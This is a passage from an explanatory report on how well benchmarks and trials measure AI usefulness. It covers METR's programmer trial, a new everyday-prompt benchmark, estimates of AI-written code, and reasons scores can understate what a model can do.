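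Becker and colleagues found that programmers in METR's first trial accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The programmers spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up the AI's work. METR's 80% time horizon uses a stricter success rate, but it doesn't show whether a model will succeed the next time it tries the same task.

Google DeepMind released Humanity's First Exam, a set of everyday prompts, on 24 November 2026. It covers 20 basic abilities and tests whether a model still answers correctly when the wording changes slightly. Google reports that frontier models have improved significantly on it in the last six months, which implies that they still made mistakes on elementary questions in 2026. Google has also invited the public to submit everyday questions that models get wrong. If it adds many of these, the failure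 rate on the test will be higher than in ordinary use. As LSDI's *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) points out, the test comes from a company that sells models, so it isn't an independent evaluation.

Slow adoption helps explain why AI has had a smaller effect on whole industries than on individual programmers. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a program to recognise AI-written code in over 30 million commits. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States, and less in other countries. The data page for the published study (2026) gives the resulting increase in code contributions as only 3.6%. People with access to a model may also use only some of its features. In the biology trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded a picture, although the work included judging cells by eye.

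Low adoption can't explain the slowdown in METR's first trial, because the programmers used AI in about five-sixths of the tasks where screen recordings showed whether they had. It also doesn't explain why output shrank from stage to stage in Demirer and colleagues' data, since everyone whose gain they measured had adopted the tools; bottlenecks fit that pattern better.

### When a score understates a model's usefulness

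A score can also understate what a model can do. Wrong answer keys lowered scores on FrontierMath, and low effort settings and small budgets can do the same. A customer who gives a model more time and money than the tester did may get better results.

People can also use work that a benchmark would mark as a failure. In early tests on some of the projects from METR's first trial, agents running Claude 3.7 Sonnet often got the main function right but left out documentation or tests. A programmer could add the missing parts, though an all-or-nothing grader would give this work zero. Even a model that usually fails can be worth using if its mistakes are easy to spot. If it completes an hour-long task 20% of the time, and instructing it and checking the result take five minutes, it saves an average of seven minutes per task.

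Short studies may miss benefits that take time to develop. In data from He and colleagues, developers produced 1.5 times their earlier output three months after adopting AI and 2 times their earlier output after nine months. Part of that growth probably came from better models. METR's first trial found no clear improvement during programmers' first 30 to 50 hours with Cursor, but that is about a week of full-time work.

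The developers who refused to give up AI for half their tasks, even for $50 an hour, evidently thought it was worth having. Some developers in METR's first trial said AI made the work less tiring. A tool that saves effort but not time would look useless in a trial that measures only hours, and Becker and colleagues couldn't determine how much of their result came from programmers accepting slower work because it was easier.
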